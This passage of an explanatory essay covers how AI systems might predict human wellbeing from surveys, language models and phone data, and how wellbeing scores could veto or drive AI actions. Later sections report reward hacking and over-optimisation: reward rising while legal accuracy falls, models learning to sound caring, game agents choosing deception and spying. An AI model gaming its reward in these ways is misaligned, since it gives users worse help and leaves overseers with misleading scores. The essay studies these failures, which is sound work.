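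It is also uncertain how well the utilities predict what a model does outside these questions. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. That is a substantial connection, but the questions were still about imaginary situations.

A developer can change these preferences with further training. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The citizens were language models playing people with profiles drawn from US census data, so Llama was trained on a model's predictions of what people would choose. The same approach could train a model on real people's comparisons of wellbeing, including disputed comparisons and comparisons of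 whole lives and gambles.

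## Predicting how people rate their own lives

Models trained on short scenarios and video clips learn from situations that people imagined or watched. Surveys instead record facts about real people's lives and how satisfied those people say they are. A model trained on a survey uses the facts about a person to predict their answer to the life-satisfaction question. The prediction covers the person's whole life rather than a moment, and it is in points of life satisfaction, to which governments already assign a monetary value.

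### Predictions from survey answers

*Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2022) tests how well life satisfaction can be predicted, using data on more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the US. It compares ordinary regression, which predicts satisfaction from a weighted sum of facts about a person, with three machine-learning methods. LASSO is a regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables to zero. The other two use decision trees, which repeatedly split people into groups (say, by income) and predict the average answer in each final group. A random forest averages the predictions of 1,000 trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones.

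Each method learned from 80% of the respondents and then predicted the answers of the other 20%. The measure of success is

R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²,

where sᵢ is a person's answer, ŝᵢ is the prediction and s̄ is the average answer. Predicting the average for everyone gives an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give 1.

The table shows results from the journal version, *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025). The "usual" variables are those researchers normally include, such as age, health, income, marital status and employment. "All" means nearly every variable in the survey, about 450 in Germany and the UK and 67 in the US. It excludes other questions about wellbeing or mental health, which would have made prediction too easy.

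| Survey | Regression, usual variables | Gradient boosting, usual variables | Regression, all variables | Gradient boosting, all variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.284 | 0.318 |
| UK | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.215 | 0.243 |
| US | 0.122 | 0.140 | 0.270 | 0.280 |

Gradient boosting always predicted best, but its R² was never more than about 0.03 higher than regression's. Leaving health variables out of the regression lowered its R² by a similar amount. Adding variables helped much more, roughly doubling R² for both methods. Someone building a wellbeing function would therefore gain more from having more information about people than from using a more sophisticated algorithm.

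Oparina and colleagues think that models using current surveys can explain at most about 0.3 of the variation in how people rate their lives. Some of the remaining variation is noise that no model could predict. They estimate the predictable share at 0.59, the correlation between people's answers on two occasions, so the best models capture about half of the predictable variation.

Predictions for individuals still have large errors. *Predicting wellbeing in empty-nesters* reports a slightly higher R² of 0.362 for 23,568 people whose children had left home, but the typical error was 1.75 points on a ten-point scale. Predicting the average for everyone would have given a typical error of about 2.2 points.

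Some studies report accuracy instead, which can be misleading. If 93% of people were satisfied, a model could reach 93% accuracy by predicting that everyone is satisfied, while missing every unhappy person. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports 93.8% accuracy on a Danish survey of 19,000 people, but the same model scored 73% on a measure that gives small categories as much weight as large ones.

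To see which variables mattered, Oparina and colleagues shuffled each variable's values among the people in the test data and measured how far R² fell. Health and personal relationships were among the most important predictors in all three countries. Personality also mattered in Germany and the UK, where people who worried a lot were less satisfied. These results mainly confirmed earlier researchers' choices of variables. The tree methods did show that satisfaction stopped rising once household income, adjusted for household size, passed about £40,000 in the UK and €50,000 in Germany. The US data showed no such limit, though they recorded income only in bands.

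### Asking a language model

A language model can predict someone's life satisfaction without first learning from survey answers, because its training text includes a great deal about what makes people happy. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 64,000 people, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. They turned each person's answers to the World Values Survey into a short profile that included age, job, health and trust in government, then asked the models how satisfied that person was with life.

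Regression missed people's actual answers by 1.37 points on average. The language models missed by 1.57 (GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3) to 1.80 (Gemma 3). The comparison favours regression, which was trained on 80% of the same survey, but a builder with survey data would have that advantage too. All the methods did worst on people who rated their lives near either end of the scale, particularly at 4 or below, and this problem was greatest for the language models.

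The models got the direction of most relationships right but the sizes wrong. They gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people feel they have, and too much to education, unemployment and poor health. A system that relied on them to compare a training course with a pay rise could easily make the wrong choice.

The models' errors were larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which probably supply less of the text that models learn from. Adjusted for individual circumstances, the survey's country averages ranged from 2.1 points below the US to 1.0 above it, but the models put most countries within half a point of the US. They failed to predict the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and predicted only slightly below-average satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

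Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to correct one of these errors by telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa. Its predictions for that region improved but were still too high. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, although the added sentence didn't mention Latin America.

The researchers blame part of the problem on models treating similar wording as similar meaning. To test this, they gave four models fabricated research on pairs of absurd activities, such as "listening to unicorn voices" and "having a dinosaur companion", which claimed that one raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. They then asked about phrases between the two in meaning. Three of the models predicted that satisfaction would decline smoothly as the phrases moved from the beneficial activity towards the harmful one. This shows that models can extrapolate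 from wording, but a person with no other information might do the same. The test is weaker evidence that wording explains the errors about education or income, where the models had plenty of real information.

Those four models are now old. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, September 2026) reports a similar exercise with six newer ones, covering 93,901 people from 66 countries. In the survey, life satisfaction rose by 0.22 points with each step up a ten-step income ladder. In the models' predictions it rose by 0.24 to 0.28 points a step, so the models slightly overstated the overall difference between rich and poor.

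The newer models still predict too little variation between people. Among people on the same income step, the standard deviation of real answers averaged 2.17 points. For the predictions, it ranged from 0.86 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 1.64 (Gemini 3.8 Flash), or 60% to 24% less. Some narrowing is expected even from good predictions. A well-calibrated predictor with an R² of 0.3 produces predictions only about 55% as spread out as the real answers (√0.3 ≈ 0.55), because it can't account for the rest of the variation. Powdthavee found that regression narrowed the spread too. But using such predictions to count miserable people would give too low a number.

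Language models may be better at predicting what people would choose than how satisfied they are. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Such predictions are useful for a desire theory of wellbeing, but people can choose a life that would not satisfy them.

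### Speech and phone data

An assistant rarely has a user's survey answers, but it may have their words or data from their phone. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) had language models rate speakers on an 18-question wellbeing scale covering areas such as autonomy and purpose in life. Most models' ratings had a statistically significant correlation with the speakers' own scores, which means the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance but could still be weak.

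Phone records seem to predict wealth better than they predict how people feel. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) linked surveys of people in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo to their phone records. Depending on the country, the predictions had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.59 with what a household owned, but only 0.01 to 0.23 with mental health. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% (0.23²) of the variation in mental health.

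Models that use phone sensor data also transfer badly from one group of people to another. *PULSE* (2026) cites a test of 18 algorithms for detecting depression, many of which did little better than chance on a dataset they had not been trained on.

Much better results are usually for groups rather than individuals. *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025), a Google study, found a correlation of 0.92 between the average intensity of smiles that phones captured on each day of the week and national survey data on happiness. People in general may smile more and feel happier at weekends, but an assistant can't tell from this whether its own user is happy.

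### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose a model predicted everyone's life satisfaction perfectly. It could still give terrible advice, because a fact that predicts satisfaction need not cause it. A predictor estimates

E[S | X = x],

the average satisfaction S of people for whom some fact X happens to have the value x. A decision requires

E[S | do(X = x)],

the average satisfaction if somebody intervened to give X that value. The two can differ whenever something else affects both X and S, or when S affects X.

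In the example of the student's course, suppose the forecast of 7.1 points for each later year came from a survey that found an average of 7.1 among people who had taken the course and 6 among those who hadn't. Suppose also that the course has no lasting effect, so confident people score 7.5 and anxious people 5.5 whatever they study. The survey would produce these averages if 80% of those who took the course were confident (0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 7.1), compared with 25% of those who didn't (0.25 × 7.5 + 0.75 × 5.5 = 6). The predictions for both groups are correct, but a student who takes the course because of them goes through the hard first year and gains nothing afterwards.

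An accurate predictor can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Imagine 1,000 people, some with chronic pain, and a drug that adds one point of life satisfaction for people in pain and does nothing for anyone else:

| | Take the drug | Don't take it |
|---|---|---|
| In chronic pain | 160 people at 5 | 40 people at 4 |
| Not in pain | 40 people at 8 | 760 people at 8 |
| Average | 5.6 | 7.8 |

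A model given data on who takes the drug but not on who is in pain would predict 5.6 for people who take it and 7.8 for people who don't. Its R² would be 0.46, higher than any in the table of survey results. A system that chose actions by predicted satisfaction would recommend that everyone stop taking the drug, with a predicted gain of 2.2 points each. In fact, 160 people would each lose a point and nobody would gain.

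Adding pain to the model would solve this problem, since the drug clearly helps within the first row. But adding every available variable can cause the opposite problem. Suppose losing a job lowers life satisfaction by 1 point, of which 0.4 comes from the lost income. A model that also includes current income will compare employed and unemployed people with the same income, so its estimate of the effect of losing a job will be only 0.6 points. The predictions may improve, but a system that used this estimate would underestimate the harm of getting someone fired.

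A variable's importance for prediction is also a poor guide to the size of its effect, because a rare event can matter a great deal to the people it happens to and still explain little of the variation across a population. If 2% of people lose their jobs in a year and each rates their life a full point lower as a result, job loss accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings when the standard deviation is 2 points (0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 4).

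Language models make it easy to confuse the two kinds of estimate. Powdthavee took 2,000 survey profiles and changed only the line about income. Each step up the income ladder raised Claude Sonnet 5's prediction by 0.154 points. This figure measures how a line of text affects Claude's prediction, but it could be mistaken for the effect of income itself because nothing else in the profiles changed. Powdthavee cites evidence that the realism of a model's simulated answers is a poor guide to how accurately it predicts the effects of real treatments.

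### Data that could support causal scores

Surveys that follow the same people for years, known as panels, can rule out some false causes. Suppose person i's satisfaction in year t is

sᵢₜ = aᵢ + b·xᵢₜ + eᵢₜ,

where aᵢ stands for everything lasting about the person, xᵢₜ is the circumstance we care about, b is its effect and eᵢₜ is everything else. Subtracting one year from the next removes aᵢ:

Δsᵢ = b·Δxᵢ + Δeᵢ.

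In the course example, confidence is part of aᵢ. A confident student scores 7.5 before the course and in the years after it, so the comparison correctly shows no lasting effect.

This can also change the conclusion about real events. Marital status is one of the stronger predictors of life satisfaction in Oparina and colleagues' surveys, so a system might count a benefit from marriage every year. But the German panel study of adaptation found a lasting effect for unemployment but not for marriage.

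In their 2022 paper, Oparina and colleagues also split each variable in the German and UK panels into a person's average over the years and that year's departure from it. The averages provided nearly all the important predictors. The main exception was whether health limited people's activities, for which yearly changes also mattered. So the models mostly predicted which kinds of people are satisfied, whereas an AI's advice can only change what happens to a person next. Yearly changes might still have large effects on the few people who experience them, as with job loss.

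Panel surveys can't separate the effects of causes that change at the same time. If people start taking a drug in the year their pain begins, and their satisfaction falls from 8 to 5, the panel will seem to show that the drug caused the drop. Two things can also cause each other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month panel in which lonely people were more likely to seek company from chatbots, which may in turn have made them lonelier. A single survey would have shown only that loneliness and seeking company from chatbots were correlated.

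Random assignment deals with both problems. If a coin flip decides who in the pain group gets the drug, those who get it will average 5 and the others 4. Lotteries similarly give out money by chance, so the lasting gains of the Swedish prize winners are stronger evidence about the effect of wealth than comparisons of rich and poor people. However, a single large prize may not have the same effect as a higher salary. The trial that paid people to give up AI assistants tested an effect on loneliness that a survey of users could only have suggested.

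A builder could combine the two kinds of evidence by predicting how satisfied someone would be without an action, then adding the effect that experiments have found for people like them. For an untreated person in pain, that gives 4 + 1 = 5. The predictions would also let experiments use fewer people. Detecting a 0.1-point effect of a new assistant took about 6,300 people in each group, but would take about 4,400 (6,300 × 0.7) if facts collected beforehand predict 30% of the variation in their answers.

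Nobody will run an experiment on every action an assistant might take, so a developer might ask a language model to estimate the missing effects. Powdthavee cites recent evidence that language models can put the effects of experimental treatments in roughly the right order but get their sizes wrong. A rough ordering could help a developer decide which kinds of advice to test first, but it isn't enough for the student, whose decision depends on whether the later gains outweigh a loss of 2 points in the first year.

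## Letting a wellbeing function choose or veto actions

A wellbeing function will make mistakes even if its builder has good causal evidence. How much these mistakes matter depends on whether the AI maximises the function's score or only uses it to veto harmful actions while pursuing another goal.

Suppose a child asks a voice assistant for a challenge. The assistant normally picks the suggestion it expects users to rate most highly, while a wellbeing function scores how each suggestion would affect the child if she followed it. Apart from the −6, these numbers are invented:

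| Suggestion | Expected rating | Wellbeing | Rating after a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a coin to the live prongs | 9 | −6 | −1 |
| Do twenty star jumps | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Phone a grandparent and learn a song | 4 | 5 | 4 |

An assistant that maximised ratings would suggest the coin, and one that maximised wellbeing would suggest the phone call. An assistant that maximised ratings but had a wellbeing veto would suggest the star jumps.

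### An artificial conscience

*Happiness* calls this kind of veto an artificial conscience. In reinforcement learning, Q(c, a) is a system's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation c. The conscience is a separate model that lowers the estimate for harmful actions:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ if the wellbeing score of the action is below τ,

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) otherwise.

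The table above uses a threshold τ of −2 and a penalty γ of 10. The textbook argues that an independent evaluator reduces the risks from the main system, which keeps its original goal.

A veto requires less of the wellbeing scale than maximising does. If each action has a certain outcome, the veto depends only on whether that outcome scores above or below the threshold τ. But the builder still has to choose τ, which is hard when the score has no natural zero.

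The formula also doesn't fully ban an action, because a high enough rating can outweigh the penalty. If the coin challenge had an expected rating of 18, it would still have 8 after the penalty and would beat the star jumps. If every available action is below the threshold, they all lose 10 points and the system chooses between them by rating alone, even if one is much less harmful than the others.

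### Tests in text games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested an artificial conscience in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. Players type commands such as "open the door" and score points for solving puzzles. Annotators spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' source code and rating harmful actions from 1 (such as trespassing) to 3 (such as murder). The games often reward immoral actions, which made up 17.2% of the actions that earned points in walkthroughs by expert players.

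The agent used a small language model, GPT-2, to propose commands and reinforcement learning to choose between them. The main version of the conscience was a model trained on everyday moral judgements. Another version used the model trained to score how pleasant short scenarios are. Immorality in the table is the sum of the marks for harm to others in one episode of up to 100 actions.

| Agent | Immorality | Share of available points earned |
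|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Moral-judgement model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Wellbeing model | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| Perfect labels from the annotators | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The main version reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, but that is roughly how much higher immorality was without the conscience than with it. The text also reports an improvement in 23 of the 25 games, while the game-by-game results show 22.

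The wellbeing model did worse than the moral-judgement model overall but better on the gravest acts, where its immorality was 0.040 compared with 0.054. That is a 26% reduction, not the 34% stated in the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that wellbeing scores may be better suited to preventing extreme harm, but the evidence is weak because such acts were rare with either model.

In a separate test, the researchers had both models score possible commands. Given one immoral command and one other command, the wellbeing model scored the immoral one as worse only 59.4% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the moral-judgement model and 50% for guessing. This may be because the wellbeing model had learned how pleasant a situation is for the narrator, and an immoral act, such as stealing a jewel, can be pleasant for the person doing it.

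The researchers set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable commands, which put τ at −1.92 for the wellbeing model. They also tried a penalty proportional to the moral-judgement model's estimate, with no threshold, but immorality rose to 2.42 and the agent earned only 3.08% of the points. Small differences between the estimates were mostly noise, and a threshold filters out most of them.

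With perfect labels, hardly any immoral actions remained, so the weak part of the design was the model that judged actions. But none of these agents got far into the games. The expert walkthroughs, which finish every game and avoid most unnecessary harm, still average 14.12 for immorality. A capable agent with a strict veto might therefore be unable to finish, and a veto could hurt performance much more than this experiment suggests.

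MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, has 134 text games and more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels cover ethical violations, power-seeking and "disutility", which counts how often the player's actions make other characters worse off but not by how much. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of the games to compare an agent trained with an artificial conscience with agents that they steered only after training. They steered by mixing two sets of probabilities:

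π(a) = (1 − α)P(a) + αS(a),

where P(a) is the trained agent's probability of choosing an action, S(a) is a probability based on a classifier that detects a particular kind of harm, and α is the weight on the classifier. If P(a) for a killing is 0.9 and S(a) is 0.1, an α of 0.5 still leaves a 50% chance of the killing. In the table, an agent that acts at random scores 100 for each kind of harm.

| Agent | Share of points | Violations | Disutility |
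|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only for points | 29.7% | 162 | 177 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 102 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 96 |

Training a conscience into the agent looks like the better option here, because it removed most of the extra harm and kept 93% of the points. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their method reduces harm the most and doesn't require retraining, but with α at 1, the agent it steered earned no more points than an agent acting at random.

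These results are weak evidence about today's language-model agents, because the language model in the comparison was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which earned only slightly more points than chance. *MoralReason* (2025) notes that few researchers had tried to align language-model agents with moral values, and that the earlier attempts it discusses were confined to scenarios from game theory. One such method, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), has an agent maximise a weighted sum of its own payoff and a moral payoff, defined as what it would get if both players followed its strategy. The moral payoff measures whether a strategy would work as a general rule, rather than anyone's wellbeing.

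### Why maximising makes errors worse

A system that picks the action with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that this happens even when the estimates are right on average. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options, each worth exactly 0. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the chosen option will be worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

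The gap grows as the system considers more options. With 100 equally good replies and the same errors, the highest score averages 2.5, and with 1,000 it averages 3.2. The gap is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. This finding still holds after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, which fixed some of its simulated figures.

Random error alone doesn't make maximising a bad idea. Suppose the true values of 100 replies also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring reply will score about 3.5 and have a true value of about 1.8, which is still much better than the typical reply's 0.

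The danger is greater when the score leaves something out altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, only some of which appear in the AI's objective. People always want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The AI keeps increasing its objective, either until it can't rise any further or without limit.

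One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the true value is the sum of all four. The system's objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. With starting values that I have chosen for illustration, the system might go through these stages:

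| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Community wellbeing | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete objective helps at first, because revenue and quality start out low. After the middle stage, the loss of diversity and community wellbeing outweighs each further gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it further to improve the attributes in its objective.

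They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or arbitrarily bad. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, no choice of incomplete objective or optimisation method avoids the loss.

A wellbeing function that left out friendship could meet these conditions if the AI had enough power and time. But the theorem covers only the eventual result of optimisation, not how quickly it arrives, and an assistant that helps a student choose a course is far from that limit. Health and friendship can also improve together for a long time before anyone has to give up one for the other.

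### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons, optimised replies for the proxy's score, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

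They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a measure of how much the system's replies differ from those it gave at the start. One method they used, best-of-n, generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, it follows R(d) = d(α − β log d). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n is most useful at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 replies and gives a gain of 1. Choosing from about 22,000 replies would bring d to 3 and reduce the gain to 0.75. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

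Proxies with more parameters or more training data allowed larger gains. But Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the benefit of extra data grows very slowly. The gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. If K isn't the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million increases the gain by only about 22%. A larger K doesn't help unless there is enough data to support it.

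Researchers have found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it when models are trained directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions using a checklist. Its training score kept rising, reaching 72%, but its score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell.

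In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45 while its reward rose. That test used only 84 questions, but on a set of 320, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points over all of training. The answers contained more citations and legal jargon than before. A model trained on a wellbeing score could similarly learn to sound caring without giving better advice.

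A more accurate score might not solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on ordinary tests, but this advantage often shrinks or reverses once another model optimises for their scores. So a wellbeing model that ranks 95% of test scenarios correctly may still be a bad target for optimisation. Retraining it on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but helps less each time.

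Optimising an imperfect score doesn't always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every reply correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Errors matter when they favour the kinds of action that optimisation finds. None of these experiments measured anyone's wellbeing, so we don't know where the peak would be for a wellbeing score.

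### Remedies and their costs

A veto avoids much of this problem because the system doesn't search for the highest wellbeing score. But the system still searches for the highest reward among the actions that pass the veto, which can lead it to harmful actions that the veto failed to block. The classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues trained missed about a tenth of the harmful choices on average. If harmful choices earn more reward than harmless ones, an agent will tend to take those that the classifier missed.

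A veto also misses whatever its score leaves out. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, point out that an attacker who knows what an ethical utility function omits can construct cases it will score wrongly. They suggest updating such functions regularly, much as democracies hold regular votes. This would help with omissions people notice, but an attacker could still exploit new ones between updates.

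A veto on harmful actions does not prevent harm by omission. If a user mentions chest pain while asking for a recipe, the veto would allow an assistant to give only the recipe, although telling the user to get help could save their life. One of the immoral paths in Hendrycks and colleagues' opening illustration is likewise a failure to help someone. A builder could block any action much worse than the best one available, but the system would then have to find the best action, and the optimiser's curse would apply again.

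A threshold can also block good actions. If the student's adviser scored only the next year and blocked anything below 5, it would block the demanding course, whose first year scores 4.

Another remedy is to trust uncertain scores less. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what we would have expected before making it, and pulls uncertain estimates further. Suppose actions of some kind have true values that average 5, with a variance of 1. A familiar action scores 6 with an error variance of 0.25, and a novel one scores 8 with an error variance of 4. The adjusted scores are

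5 + (6 − 5) × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 5.8 and 5 + (8 − 5) × 1/(1 + 4) = 5.6,

so the familiar action is now slightly better. This is an adjustment for errors in the score, separate from any attitude to risk in the outcome.

The drawback is that the system will miss some good new ideas, and the builder has to know how large the errors are. One way to estimate them is to train several models and measure how much their scores differ. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that combining models or adjusting scores pessimistically can reduce over-optimisation. But models trained on the same data may all be wrong in the same way. If the labels cover only the narrator's feelings, every model's score might leave out the people on the tracks, and the scores could still agree closely.

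A developer can also limit how hard the system optimises. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer. It starts from a set of actions that we consider fairly safe, such as replies that human advisers would plausibly give, and chooses at random from the top fraction q by score. If q is 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original set. If one reply in a million is disastrous but has the highest score, a maximiser that finds it will choose it every time, while the quantilizer will choose it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

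The quantilizer loses some of the benefit in exchange. In the earlier example with 100 replies, choosing at random from the top tenth gives an average true value of about 1.2 instead of 1.8. Any faults in the original set also carry over, and a system that sends a million replies could still choose the disastrous one about ten times.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general argument for limits. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results, but the right amount is hard to know. Gao and colleagues could see when the gold score began to fall, but a developer might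 not learn that real wellbeing had begun to fall until years too late.

Keeping several scores separate prevents a large gain in one good from hiding a loss in another. An action might have to pass separate tests for health, autonomy and friendship. But more tests mean more false alarms. If ten independent tests each block 10% of acceptable actions, only about 35% will pass them all. Guarding against one harm can also increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that steering game-playing agents away from killing tended to come with more deception and spying, probably because these were milder alternatives available in the games.

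Finally, people could overrule the system or change its objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the system might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately, which produces no benefit. If it never wastes resources, people can do better by repeatedly updating its objective to list the attributes that matter most to them at the moment. Each small step then makes them better off, until further gains in the listed and unlisted attributes matter equally.

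The other solution is to have the system leave every unlisted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. This is hard in practice because nobody has a full list of what to leave alone. In theory, combining this restriction with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome.

People can control the system only if they notice problems quickly and it doesn't interfere with their decisions. Both conditions are doubtful when the system's decisions affect wellbeing. Loneliness may take months to develop, nobody can review millions of conversations, and users tend to approve of flattering replies. Human override is most useful for a few large decisions that people have time to examine.

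### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published guidelines tell models to consider users' long-term wellbeing but don't assign it a number. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. It warns against flattery and encouraging reliance that the user wouldn't endorse on reflection, but also against paternalism. OpenAI's Model Spec also discourages flattery, and a 2025 revision tells models to support users' relationships with other people instead of encouraging isolation or emotional dependence on the assistant.

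Both documents set some firm prohibitions and leave much else to judgement. The prohibitions work like a veto, except that they apply to listed kinds of behaviour rather than to scores below a threshold. The use of judgement resembles keeping several considerations separate, with no fixed rate for trading autonomy against happiness. This avoids the false precision of a single scale, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check how a model weighs a user's wishes against their later wellbeing.

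Training can still turn written guidelines into a score to optimise. If a developer has another model grade replies against the guidelines, a reply can earn a high grade for sounding concerned about the user. The checklist in the medical experiment was also a set of written criteria, and it didn't prevent over-optimisation.
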